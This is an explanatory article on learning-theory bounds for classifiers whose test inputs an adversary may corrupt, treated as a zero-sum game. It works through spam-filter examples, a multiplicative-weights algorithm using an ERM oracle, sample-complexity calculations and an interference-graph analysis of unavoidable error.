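# Generalisation bounds for learners facing adversarially corrupted test inputs, treated as a zero-sum game

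## The learning problem: clean training data, corrupted test inputs

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an e-mail. Machine-learning methods build the rule from labelled examples. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how far the rule's error on new inputs can exceed its error on those examples, and so how many examples are enough. The classical bounds assume that new inputs come from the same source as the training examples. That assumption fails when someone deliberately alters them. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, trace research on such tampering back more than two decades, though most of the attention dates from work after 2013 on fooling neural networks with small changes to images.

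The learner trains on clean examples, but at test time an adversary may change every input within known limits, and the learner must still give the original label. *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs* (Feige, Mansour and Schapire, 2015) models this as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2021) extends the bounds to infinite sets of rules. Two results from August and September 2026 settled how much data problems with two labels need in the worst case. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) proves that robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, when some available rule is perfect. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved it without that condition.

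### A spam filter whose senders make known edits

Spam is a useful example because textbooks already use it to illustrate learning without an adversary. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) describe a learner that takes old e-mails users have marked as spam or not spam, picks out words that indicate spam, and checks new e-mails for them. Spammers can rewrite their messages in response, and *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) reports that inserting good or bad words is enough to do serious damage to spam detectors.

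Suppose the filter's designer knows the senders' tricks. Senders can respell a suspicious word ("lottery" becomes "l0ttery"), delete it, or add a harmless phrase at the end. Each permitted combination of edits turns a message x into a new version, and the set of all these versions is the corruption set ρ(x). Some papers call this the perturbation set and write it U(x). Let k be the largest number of versions that any one message has, with k = 100 for the spam filter. The definition does not use distance, so a version need not resemble the original. For images, ρ(x) is usually the set of all images whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most a small amount, so it is infinite.

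One round of the test phase goes like this:

1. A clean message x arrives at random from a distribution D, with its correct label y.
2. The adversary sees x and picks one version z from ρ(x).
3. The learner sees z, and only z, and predicts a label.
4. The learner pays a loss of 1 if the prediction differs from y, and 0 if it matches.

The label y belongs to the clean message. It stays the same whatever the adversary does, because editing a spam message does not make it legitimate.

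In step 2, the adversary sees x before modifying it, so it can treat every message differently. Feige and colleagues compare this with an earlier model, due to Mansour and others, in which the adversary commits to one modification rule before the input arrives. Expressing the stronger adversary's freedom as a choice among fixed rules would require a separate rule for every way of assigning a version to each possible message. With three possible messages and 100 versions of each, that makes a million rules. Against this stronger adversary, even the best learner may have a higher error rate.

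Feige and colleagues give two reasons to plan for the worst case, using the example of a company that decides from performance data which employees deserve a bonus. First, a guarantee against the worst adversary also holds against any milder one, including honest mistakes in the data. Second, some corruption is malicious, and a model of random error would describe it badly. A manager may, for instance, round friends' hours up and everyone else's down.

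### Robust risk and what the learner knows

The learner's score is the robust risk, the expected loss after the adversary has chosen the worst version of each input:

R(h) = E[ max over z in ρ(x) of loss(h(z), y) ]

Here h is the learner's rule, and the expectation runs over clean pairs (x, y) from D. The maximum sits inside the expectation because the adversary chooses afresh for each x. The learner cannot compute R(h), since D is unknown, but can compute the empirical robust risk, which is the same quantity averaged over the n training examples:

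R̂(h) = (1/n) · Σᵢ max over z in ρ(xᵢ) of loss(h(z), yᵢ)

Suppose a filter flags any message containing the word "lottery". In a training sample of ten messages, all five spam messages contain the word, and none of the five legitimate messages contains it in any version. The filter's ordinary training error is zero. If four of the spam messages have a version without the word, the filter fails on those four, and its empirical robust risk is 4/10, or 0.4. When each message's only version is itself, so that ρ(x) = {x}, robust risk equals ordinary risk.

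The learner may also randomise. A mixture is a probability distribution over rules, and its loss is the average of their losses, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a message has three versions and the learner has three filters, and each version fools a different filter. Any single filter has a loss of 1 on that message, because the adversary picks the version that fools it. A mixture that gives each filter probability 1/3 has a loss of 1/3, whichever version the adversary sends. The adversary may know the probabilities but has to choose z before the learner draws a filter.

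The value of the game, which Attias and colleagues write as v, is the smallest robust risk that any mixture can achieve. A mixture is ε-optimal if its robust risk is at most v + ε. Feige and colleagues find such mixtures on a training sample by treating the contest as a matrix game.

The learner has the map ρ and a sample of clean labelled messages drawn independently from D. It does not know D or the correct labels of messages outside the sample. Knowing ρ is a strong assumption, since a real spam filter is unlikely to have a complete list of what spammers will try. Feige and colleagues also assume that the learner can look up which clean messages could have produced a given z. Attias and colleagues require only access to ρ during training.

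### How this differs from poisoning and noise

Every training example in this model is genuine. Montasser's *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) explicitly distinguishes this problem from learning with an adversarial training set. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training examples so that the learned predictor is already compromised before anyone uses it, and a theorem about test-time corruption gives no protection against this. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David have this kind of attack in mind when they mention a spammer who tries to mislead the designer of a spam filter.

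Noise models differ in how much of the data they corrupt. Under random classification noise, some labels are flipped by chance. Under malicious noise, an adversary replaces a small fraction of the examples with anything it chooses. Feige and colleagues contrast this with their own adversary, which can corrupt every example, but only in a limited way. Out of 1,000 messages, malicious noise at a rate of 5% would replace about 50 and leave about 950 unchanged. The test-time adversary may alter all 1,000, but each has at most 100 possible forms and keeps its true label. The learner therefore can't rely on most test inputs being clean, but it has a list of every possible corruption of each training message.

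### Terms from learning theory

A hypothesis is a candidate rule, and the hypothesis class H is the fixed set of candidates that the learner works with. One simple class contains, for each cut-off a, the filter that flags a message if the number of suspicious words in it is at least a.

**Empirical risk minimisation**, or ERM, chooses the hypothesis in H with the lowest training error. For the cut-off filters, the learner tries every cut-off and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes. Robust ERM instead minimises the empirical robust risk, which counts a mistake on a message if the filter misclassifies even one of its 100 versions. Montasser treats robust ERM as the idealised form of adversarial training, the common practice of fitting a model to the training examples and altered copies of them.

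A **proper** learner, such as ERM, must return a hypothesis in H. An **improper** learner may return a predictor outside H, such as a majority vote, but is still compared with the best hypothesis in H. Each version of the message fools only one of the three filters above, so their majority vote is always correct on that message, though the vote need not belong to H.

A problem is **realizable** if some hypothesis in H has zero robust risk, meaning that one of the filters labels every version of every message correctly. The **agnostic** case doesn't assume this, and the learner only has to come close to the best hypothesis in H. If the best filter has a robust risk of 0.08 and the permitted excess is ε = 0.1, the learner's robust risk must be at most 0.18. A problem can be realizable on clean mail but not once senders can edit their messages, because a filter that labels every original correctly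 may still mislabel an edited version.

The **VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension** of a class, written d, measures how flexible the class is. A class shatters a set of points if its hypotheses can label those points in every possible way, and d is the size of the largest set it shatters. The cut-off filters have d = 1. They can flag or clear any single message that contains a suspicious word, but no cut-off flags a message with two such words while clearing one with five. Intervals on a line have d = 2, and rectangles in the plane with sides parallel to the axes have d = 4.

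Shattering matters because it stops the learner from inferring unseen labels from the ones it has seen. If a class shatters ten points and the learner has seen the labels of five, every labelling of the other five is still possible. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that if H shatters a set of 2n points, then for any learner with n examples there is a realizable distribution on which, with probability at least 1/7, the learner's error is at least 1/8.

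Conversely, a finite d limits the number of ways even an infinite class can label a sample. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label n points in at most (en/d)^d ways once n is larger than d + 1. For d = 10 and n = 1,000, this bound is about 2 × 10²⁴, compared with roughly 10³⁰¹ possible labellings.

Several related measures extend the VC dimension. The dual VC dimension swaps the roles of points and hypotheses, the graph dimension handles more than two labels, and the fat-shattering dimension handles real-valued predictions.

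**Uniform convergence** means that training risk and true risk are close for every hypothesis in the class at once. If every filter's training error is within 0.05 of its true error, then the filter with the lowest training error has a true error within 0.1 of the lowest in the class. The guarantee must cover all hypotheses at once because ERM uses the training data to select its hypothesis, so it is prone to select one whose training error is low only by chance.

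In ordinary binary classification, a class has uniform convergence exactly when its VC dimension d is finite, which is also exactly when empirical risk minimisation (ERM) works. Robust learning needs uniform convergence for the robust losses. These losses form a different class of functions, which can have infinite VC dimension even when d is finite.

**Rademacher complexity** measures how well a class can fit pure noise. Take a sample w₁, …, wₙ, toss a fair coin for each point to get a sign σᵢ of +1 or −1, and find the function in the class that best matches the signs:

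Rad(F) = E over σ of [ sup over f in F of (1/n) · Σᵢ σᵢ f(wᵢ) ]

A class with a single function has Rademacher complexity 0, because the function's correlation with random signs averages to zero. A class of ±1-valued functions that can produce every pattern on the sample has complexity 1. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that the largest amount by which any function's true risk exceeds its training risk is on average at most twice the expected Rademacher complexity. The measure applies directly to loss functions, and Attias and colleagues use it for a loss that contains a maximum over k corruptions.

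### The cost of ordinary learning

The standard framework is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The learner fixes an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. For every distribution D, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random sample, its output must have risk at most ε in the realizable case, or at most ε above that of the best hypothesis in the agnostic case. The sample complexity is the smallest number of examples with which some learner can meet this requirement.

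For ordinary learning with two labels, the sample complexities are, up to constant factors:

| Case | Examples needed | With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, leaving out the δ term |
|---|---|---|
| Realizable | (d + log(1/δ)) / ε | 100 |
| Agnostic | (d + log(1/δ)) / ε² | 1,000 |

In the realizable case, the textbook upper bound multiplies d by an extra factor of log(1/ε). Hanneke and Shaeiri credit a 2016 result by Hanneke with removing this factor.

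The two cases differ so much because it is easier to detect that a hypothesis makes mistakes than to measure how often it makes them. In the realizable case, the learner can discard any hypothesis that errs even once. The probability that a hypothesis with true error above ε makes no mistakes on n examples is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, or about 3 in 100,000 when ε = 0.1 and n = 100.

In the agnostic case every hypothesis may make mistakes, so the learner has to estimate error rates. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a given hypothesis's error rate on n examples differs from its true error rate by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). For ε = 0.1, this bound is 27% with 100 examples, which is too high to be useful, and about 4 in a billion with 1,000. It applies to one hypothesis at a time, and a bound that covers the whole class at once also depends on d.

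For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the agnostic yardstick is d/ε² = 1,000 clean examples, before constants. Setting δ = 0.05 would raise it to about 1,300, which is not an important difference. The yardstick does not depend on the number of corruptions, k = 100. If robustness multiplied the requirement by k, the spam filter would need 100,000 examples.

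## A finite set of hypotheses: solving the game on a training sample

In the simplest case, the class H is a finite list of hypotheses. Feige and colleagues assume that the learner has an ERM oracle, a routine that performs ordinary ERM on any list of labelled inputs. They call it an oracle because their argument does not depend on how it works. The oracle ignores corruption, but calling it repeatedly on suitably weighted data is enough to learn robustly. Their proof first shows how to find a near-optimal mixture for the training sample, then bounds how much worse that mixture can do on new inputs.

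### The loss matrix

For each clean input x with label y, draw up a table with one row for every corruption z in ρ(x) and one column for every hypothesis h in H. The entries record who wins:

M_x(z, h) = 1 if h(z) ≠ y, and 0 if h(z) = y

The adversary picks a row and the learner picks a column. The learner's strategy is a mixture Q, which gives each hypothesis h a probability Q(h). It has to use the same Q for every input, because it never sees x. The adversary does see x, so it has a separate probability distribution P_x over the rows of each table. The expected loss on x is then

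P_xᵀ M_x Q = Σ_z Σ_h P_x(z) · Q(h) · M_x(z, h)

and the value of the game is

v = min over Q of max over P of E_x[ P_xᵀ M_x Q ]

Here P is the collection of distributions P_x. The maximum can move outside the expectation because P has a separate entry for each x, so the adversary can still treat each input differently.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that the two players can swap places without changing the value:

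min over Q of max over P of E_x[ P_xᵀ M_x Q ] = max over P of min over Q of E_x[ P_xᵀ M_x Q ]

The learner announces its strategy first on the left, and the adversary does on the right. Announcing first is normally a disadvantage, but not when both players may randomise.

Take again the message with three versions, each of which fools a different filter:

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
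| z₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| z₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Without randomisation, the loss depends on who moves first. It is 1 if the learner must announce a single filter first, but 0 if the adversary must announce a single version first, since the learner can then pick a filter that gets it right. With randomisation, the loss is 1/3 in either order. The learner achieves this with the uniform mixture. No mixture of these filters can do better, because every filter errs on exactly one version, so an adversary that sends each version with probability 1/3 always causes an expected loss of 1/3.

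The right-hand side of the equality is useful because its inner problem is easy. Once P is fixed, a mixture's loss is a weighted average of its hypotheses' losses, so no mixture beats the best single hypothesis. That hypothesis minimises the ordinary error on a list of corrupted inputs, where version z of training example i has weight P_xᵢ(z)/n. The inner problem is therefore ERM, with no maximum to compute. For 1,000 messages with ten versions each, the list has at most 10,000 entries.

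An ERM routine that doesn't accept weights also works. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) gives a reduction that builds a synthetic dataset from the weighted one and runs ordinary ERM on it once. This produces a near-optimal solution to the weighted problem, except with a small probability that the user can set.

### An adversary that commits first

Treating corruption as a zero-sum game is a slightly older idea. In *Robust Probabilistic Inference*, joint work by Mansour, Aviad Rubinstein and Moshe Tennenholtz, the adversary selects one of a limited number of modification rules, and the predictor tries to infer the true state from the modified observations. Given a routine for ordinary Bayesian inference, their near-optimal predictor runs in time polynomial in the number of observations and the number of rules.

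For a learner with a class H, an adversary that commits to its rule in advance puts the maximum outside the expectation, with a single choice of rule r for all inputs:

min over Q of max over r of E_x[ expected loss of Q on r(x) ]

An adversary that sees the message before choosing an edit can cause many more errors than one that must commit to an edit in advance. Suppose two messages are equally likely, and there is one filter. Misspelling a word fools the filter only on the first message, and deleting the word fools it only on the second. An adversary that must commit to one edit causes an error rate of 1/2, even if it chooses by tossing a coin. An adversary that sees the message first causes an error rate of 1. The committed adversary is also simpler to compute against, because one list of probabilities over the rules describes its strategy for the whole sample, whereas Feige and colleagues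 need a list for every training example.

### Drawing a hypothesis or taking a vote

The uniform mixture has a loss of 1/3 only if the adversary has to choose z before the learner draws a filter. If the adversary can see the draw first, the loss goes back to 1. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Agnostic Multi-Robust Learning Using ERM*, describe the 2015 guarantee with the adversary choosing first.

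In practice this means a fresh draw for every prediction, which is also how *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) defines a mixture. If a company draws one filter at random and then runs it for a year, spammers can find its weak spot by trial and error. The model covers only one attempt per message, and even fresh draws give limited protection against repeated attempts. If a spammer can send the same message three times and needs only one copy to get through, the uniform mixture lets at least one through with probability 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%.

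A majority vote has no draw to hide, and on the three-filter message its loss is 0. In general a vote can also do worse than the mixture, but never more than twice as badly, and the proof is short. Suppose the vote errs on some version z of x. Then at least half of the mixture's weight is on hypotheses that err on z, so the mixture's loss on x is at least 1/2. The vote's loss on x is 1, which is at most twice that. Where the vote is right on every version its loss is 0, and there is nothing to prove. Averaging over inputs gives

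robust risk of the vote ≤ 2 × robust risk of the mixture

The vote's robust risk can be exactly twice the mixture's. Suppose that for 16% of inputs, some version fools exactly half of the hypotheses, and that no version of any other input fools any of them. If ties count as errors, the mixture's robust risk is 8% and the vote's is 16%. The vote can also do much better than the mixture. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015), which concerns ordinary inputs, points out that if slightly less than half of the weight errs on every input, the vote is perfect while a randomly drawn voter is wrong almost half the time. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) proves the same factor of two when the adversary uses the worst of a random sample of perturbations.

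Some applications need a single fixed classifier. Ahmadi and colleagues study attacks in which someone sticks a printed patch on an object to fool an image classifier. An existing defence, PatchCleanser, blanks out parts of the image to try to cover the patch, and it works only if one classifier is right under every pair of blanked-out regions. A mixture doesn't provide that, so they take the majority vote and accept the factor of two. They guarantee that the vote has a robust risk of at most 2·OPT + ε, where OPT is the robust risk of the best single hypothesis. With OPT = 0.08 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.26, compared with the 0.18 that agnostic learning normally requires.

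Whether randomising helps depends on what the players are allowed to do. *Randomization matters* proves that in its version of the game, every deterministic classifier has a mixture that beats it. Feige and colleagues prove that a deterministic rule can be optimal when the learner knows the distribution and may use any rule. In the three-filter example, the mixture beats every filter in H only because H does not include the filters' majority vote.

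### Why one call to ERM is not enough

Running ERM once on a list of every version of every training example works if some hypothesis gets the whole list right. When none does, this shortcut can fail badly, and Ahmadi and colleagues give an example.

The game can be illustrated with 200 inputs on a line, of which 100 are positive and lie at +1 and 100 are negative and lie at −1. Each input has 100 corrupted versions, and each hypothesis is a cut-off that labels everything to its right positive. Almost all the corrupted versions stay on the same side of 0 as the original input, at +0.75 or −0.75. The difficulty is at 0, which holds one version of each of 99 positive inputs and all 100 versions of a single negative input.

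A cut-off just to the right of 0 misclassifies the 99 positive versions, and one just to the left misclassifies the 100 negative versions. ERM minimises the total number of mistakes, so it puts the cut-off on the right. But those 99 mistakes belong to 99 different inputs, and the adversary needs only one mistake per input, so the robust error is 99/200, or 49.5%. With the cut-off on the left, all 100 mistakes belong to one input, and the robust error is 0.5%.

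ERM failed because it gave every version of an input equal weight, including the many that an adversary would never send. It needs most of the weight to be on the harmful versions of each input. But which versions are harmful depends on the hypothesis, so the algorithm has to find the weights and the hypotheses together.

### The algorithm

Feige and colleagues adapt a method from game theory in which one player updates its strategy gradually while the other always makes its best reply. The learner simulates both players on the training sample. It keeps a separate set of weights for each example, one for each corrupted version.

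1. Set every weight to 1.
2. Within each example's table, divide the weights by their sum. This gives the adversary's current distribution over that example's versions.
3. Call the ERM oracle on the weighted list of all versions. Call the result h_t, where t is the number of the round.
4. Multiply the weight of every version that h_t gets wrong by 1 + η, where η is a small positive number. Leave the other weights alone.
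5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until T rounds are complete. Return the mixture that draws one of h₁, …, h_T with equal probability.

Dividing within each table keeps every example's total weight the same. If the algorithm divided by the total across all tables instead, an adversary could put all its weight on a few hard messages. The real adversary can't do that, because the distribution D determines which messages arrive.

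With the same 200 inputs and η = 0.05, every version starts round 1 with a 1/100 share of the weight in its table. The shares of the versions that the right cut-off gets wrong add up to 99 × 1/100 = 0.99, and for the left cut-off they add up to 1, so ERM chooses the right cut-off, as before. Step 4 then raises the weights of the 99 positive versions at 0 from 1 to 1.05. In round 2 the total for the right cut-off is 99 × 1.05/100.05, or about 1.04, so ERM switches to the left cut-off. It chooses the left cut-off in every later round too, because that cut-off gets every version of the one negative input wrong, so their weights rise together and their shares don't change. After 1,842 rounds (a number explained below), the mixture contains the right cut-off once and the left one 1,841 times, and its robust error on the sample is 0.53%.

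### The regret bound

The proof follows the total weight in each table. Let F_i(t) be the loss of h_t on example i under the adversary's current distribution, which is the share of table i's weight on versions that h_t gets wrong. Step 4 multiplies exactly that share by 1 + η, so the total weight of the table grows by a factor of 1 + η·F_i(t). A table starts with a total of at most k, so after T rounds

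total weight of table i ≤ k · Πₜ (1 + η·F_i(t))

Now let C_i be the largest number of rounds in which any one version of example i fooled the current hypothesis. That version alone has a weight of (1 + η) raised to the power C_i, and the table's total cannot be smaller than one of its entries:

(1 + η)^C_i ≤ k · Πₜ (1 + η·F_i(t))

Take logarithms, and use the fact that u − u² ≤ ln(1 + u) ≤ u for every u ≥ 0:

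C_i · (η − η²) ≤ ln k + η · Σₜ F_i(t)

Divide by η and rearrange:

C_i − Σₜ F_i(t) ≤ η·C_i + (ln k)/η

The left-hand side is the adversary's regret on example i. The sum of the F_i(t) is the loss that the adversary caused while adjusting its weights. C_i is the loss it could have caused by sending the single best version every time, had it known all T hypotheses in advance. Since C_i is at most T, choosing η = √(ln k / T) limits the regret to 2√(T ln k), which is small compared with T when T is large.

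Small regret for the adversary makes the learner's mixture good, for two reasons.

- In every round h_t is a best reply to the adversary's current weights, so its average loss is no more than that of an optimal mixture against the same weights. That is at most v_S, the value of the game on the sample. The average of F_i(t) over all examples and rounds is therefore at most v_S.
- C_i/T is the share of the hypotheses h₁, …, h_T that the most successful version of example i fools. The average of C_i/T over the examples is therefore the empirical robust risk of the mixture.

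Together these give

R̂(mixture) ≤ v_S + 2√(ln k / T)

The averaged weight tables are also a near-optimal strategy for the adversary. A designer can read off from them which edits to worry about.

The proof also gives a stopping rule, which the paper does not discuss. The average loss of h₁, …, h_T during training is at most v_S, and the robust error of the mixture is at least v_S. The learner can compute both numbers and stop once they are close. For the 200 inputs they are 0.50% and 0.53%, a much smaller gap than the proof guarantees.

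### How many rounds

Feige and colleagues state that T ≥ 4|S| ln k / ε² rounds are enough, where |S| is the number of training examples. With |S| = 1,000, k = 10 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 921,000 oracle calls.

The factor |S| is unnecessary if ε measures the average error per example, which is how robust risk is defined. The paper does not make this calculation, but it takes one line from the inequality above. The excess 2√(ln k / T) is at most ε as soon as

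T ≥ 4 ln k / ε²

which is about 921 rounds for the same numbers. If each call took a minute, the whole run would take 15 hours instead of 21 months.

The extra factor comes from the last step of the paper's proof, which sums losses over the sample instead of averaging them and then replaces the sum of the C_i by T. But each C_i can be as large as T, so the correct upper bound on the sum is |S|·T. A total error of ε would then take 4|S|² ln k / ε² rounds, and an average error of ε takes 4 ln k / ε². The paper's figure is still sufficient for the average error, but in this example it is 1,000 times larger than necessary.

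Ahmadi and colleagues later restated the guarantee for average error with the same term, 2√(ln k / T), so the smaller count has also been published. The larger one still seems to have had some influence. In *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020) describe this line of work as a way of turning ordinary learners into robust ones, and criticise its extension to infinite classes for needing a number of oracle calls proportional to k log² k. This is the sample size they quote, k log k, multiplied by another log k. Without the factor |S|, only the single log k would remain.

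Some dependence on log k may be unavoidable. Montasser and colleagues construct corruption sets for which any method that treats the ordinary learner as a black box must call it at least about log k times. Their lower bound assumes only that the black box is a valid PAC learner. An ERM oracle is a stronger assumption, so the result doesn't strictly rule out a method that makes fewer calls here. Still, log k grows slowly, so going from 10 versions per message to 100 only doubles the number of rounds, from 921 to 1,842, although each call also has to process ten times as many versions.

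The proof handles each example separately, so it also works when examples have different weights. Ahmadi and colleagues use this to spread errors across groups, by running the algorithm inside a second loop that shifts weight towards the groups with the most errors. In their example, a self-driving car's vision system has an average robust error of 1%, which could be very dangerous if the errors all fell on neighbouring frames of the video, so they treat neighbouring frames as a group.

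### From the sample to new inputs

So far everything concerns the training sample. For one fixed hypothesis, moving to new inputs is easy. Its robust loss on any example is 0 or 1, and taking a maximum over k versions does not change that. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies as it does in ordinary learning, and k does not appear. To cover all of H at once, add up the failure probabilities of its members (a union bound). This shows that

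n ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²)

examples are enough. For |H| = 1,024, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, that is 531.

However, the algorithm returns a mixture, and even two hypotheses have infinitely many mixtures, so a union bound over them is impossible. Feige and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing each mixture with an average of a small number of hypotheses.

N hypotheses drawn independently from the mixture, with repeats allowed and equal weights, can approximate it. On any fixed corrupted input z, the expected share of these hypotheses that err is the mixture's loss on z. Because the draws are independent, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the actual share differs from this loss by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2Nε²), which is 1% for ε = 0.1 and N = 265. So about 1/ε² hypotheses, times a logarithmic factor, are enough to approximate any mixture, however many hypotheses it contains.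 *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* uses the same sampling argument for zero-sum games in general. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the opponent has c pure strategies, a player can get within ε of the optimum by choosing uniformly from about ln(c)/(2ε²) pure strategies.

Short averages are easy to count. There are at most |H|^N of them, and the logarithm of that number is N·log|H|. The union bound now requires about N·log|H|/ε² examples. One factor of 1/ε² comes from estimating an error rate to within ε, and N supplies the other. Feige and colleagues arrive at

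|S| ≥ (1/ε⁴) · log(|H|/δ)

For |H| = 1,024, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this is about 99,000 examples.

That number is only a rough guide. The proof reaches a gap of 5ε and then rescales it to ε, which should multiply the sample size by a constant that the stated bound leaves out. The argument is also incomplete, because the sampling step only shows that a short average is accurate on one fixed z. The robust loss is a maximum over k versions, and an average that is likely to be accurate on any one version may still be far off on at least one of the k. To be accurate on all k at once, N has to grow with log k. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) has the same logarithm in a similar result, which makes a classifier that relies on random noise deterministic by fixing a number of random draws proportional to the log of the number of corruptions.

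The smaller round count offers a way to repair the bound with all constants included. This calculation is not in the paper either. The algorithm's output is already an average of T hypotheses, with T = 4 ln k / ε², so a union bound can run over all averages of that length directly:

n ≥ (T · ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²)

For k = 10 and the same values as before, this gives about 320,000 examples. The leading term is 2 · ln k · ln|H| / ε⁴, so the repair introduces a factor of ln k and leaves the 1/ε⁴ unchanged. This argument would fail with the paper's own round count, because T then grows in proportion to |S| and every new training example would add more averages to control than it could offset. That may be why the paper needed the short averages.

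The mixture is within ε of the best possible on the sample, and its risk on new inputs may be another ε higher, so its risk can exceed v by about 2ε (plus a much smaller term, because the value on the sample can differ from v). Reducing this excess to 0.1 requires halving ε, which multiplies the 320,000 by 16.

A class of 1,024 hypotheses has a VC dimension of at most 10, since shattering d points takes 2^d hypotheses. The yardstick for ordinary agnostic learning is therefore at most 1,000 examples, and the 2015 bound is about 100 times that, which is the extra 1/ε². The simple count of 531 shows that robustness as such is not to blame, at least for a learner that only wants to match the best single hypothesis in a finite class. The extra factor comes from competing with mixtures, and from the way the proof counts them. (When Ahmadi and colleagues extended the algorithm to infinite classes,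 their bound still had a 1/ε⁴.)

For a class of only 1,024 hypotheses, the learner doesn't need the oracle-based algorithm. It can compute the empirical robust risk of every hypothesis and keep the best, or find the optimal mixture exactly by solving a linear program with about 2,000 variables and 10,000 constraints (for 1,000 examples with ten versions each). *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games* notes that the exact solution of an exponentially large game is generally too big to write down. The oracle-based algorithm is meant for classes of that size and never lists H. Feige and colleagues show that it runs in time polynomial in k, 1/ε, log(1/δ) and log|H|, given a fast ERM routine for the class.

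## A known distribution: the error no learner can avoid

The sample sizes above are the price of not knowing the distribution. Suppose the learner does know D, can look up the correct label of any clean input, and may use any prediction rule instead of one from a class H. A sample can then teach it nothing, and whatever error remains comes from the corruptions alone. Feige and colleagues call this the inference setting. With labels 0 and 1, its value is

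v = min over all rules h of E[ max over z in ρ(x) of |h(z) − y| ]

where h(z) is the probability that the learner answers 1, or "positive", on seeing z.

Error is unavoidable when two inputs with different labels can be corrupted into the same input. Suppose a spammer can delete a word from "Claim your lottery prize", and a school's genuine message "Claim your raffle prize" can also lose a word. The filter may receive "Claim your prize" in either case, and either label would be wrong for one of the two messages.

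### The interference graph

We can count such collisions with what Feige and colleagues call the interference graph. It has the positive inputs on the left and the negative inputs on the right, and an edge joins a positive input to a negative one if they share at least one corrupted version. The graph is bipartite because no edge joins two inputs on the same side.

This example has six equally likely inputs: positives a, b and c, and negatives u, v and w. The edges are a–u, a–v and b–u. Inputs a and u share the version z₁, a and v share z₂, and b and u share z₃. Inputs c and w have no edges, so the learner can always get them right.

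The adversary looks for a matching, which is a set of edges with no endpoint in common. The edges a–v and b–u form one. The adversary sends z₂ whenever a or v arrives and z₃ whenever b or u arrives, and may do anything with c and w. A learner that sees z₂ can't tell a from v, so it is wrong on one of them, and likewise for b and u when it sees z₃. The learner therefore makes two errors in six, even if it knows the policy. The choice of matching matters, because the edge a–u is a matching that no other edge can join, but it forces only one error.

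The learner looks for a vertex cover, which is a set of inputs that touches every edge. One cover is {a, u}. The learner gives up on the inputs in the cover and gets all the others right. When it receives z, it lists the clean inputs that could have produced z, crosses out those in the cover, and predicts the label of whatever is left:

| Version received | Possible clean inputs | Left after crossing out a and u | Prediction |
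|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | a, u | none | either label |
| z₂ | a, v | v | negative |
| z₃ | b, u | b | positive |

Inputs outside the cover that can produce the same z all have the same label. If a positive and a negative input can both produce z, an edge joins them, so the cover contains at least one of the two. The rule can therefore err only on a and u, and its robust risk is at most 2/6. The adversary can force a risk of 2/6, so the value of the game is 1/3.

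The covers {a, b} and {u, v} also have size 2. If "positive" means spam, the rule built from {a, b} lets some spam through but never blocks a legitimate message, and the rule built from {u, v} does the reverse. The two rules have the same loss, although most email users would prefer one to the other.

When the inputs are not equally likely, the learner wants the cover with the smallest total probability, and the adversary uses a fractional matching, which gives each edge a weight so that the weights at any input add up to no more than its probability. Let a have probability 0.3, u and w 0.2 each, and b, c and v 0.1 each. The best cover is {u, v}, with total probability 0.3. A matching with weights of 0.2 on a–u and 0.1 on a–v also adds up to 0.3. The adversary carries out this matching by turning a into z₁ two-thirds of the time and into z₂ otherwise. It needs to randomise because if it announces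 a policy that sends each input to a single version, it can force an error of only 0.2.

### Why one fixed rule is enough

The learner in these examples never randomises, and Feige and colleagues prove that with two labels it never has to. Given any randomised rule h, the learner can instead draw one threshold t uniformly between 0 and 1 and answer "positive" on every z with h(z) ≥ t. A positive input is safe from the adversary if its lowest h(z) is at least t, which happens with probability min h(z). The adversary can fool the learner on a negative input if its highest h(z) is at least t, which happens with probability max h(z). Both probabilities are the same under h. The robust risk of the threshold rules, averaged over t, therefore equals that of h, so at least one threshold does as well as h or better.

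The argument also explains the König–Egerváry theorem, which states that the heaviest matching and the lightest cover in a bipartite graph have equal weight. A fixed rule gives only one label to the version shared by the two ends of an edge, so it must be wrong on at least one end. The inputs on which it fails therefore form a cover, and the learner's best robust risk is the weight of the lightest cover. Now suppose the adversary announces its policy first. At each z, the learner errs on whichever label is less likely there. Pairing that label's probability with an equal amount from the other label gives a fractional matching whose total weight is the learner's error. The adversary's best guarantee is the weight of the heaviest fractional matching, which equals the weight of the lightest cover by the minimax theorem.

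Mixing can still help when H leaves out the threshold rules, as it left out the majority vote in the three-filter example.

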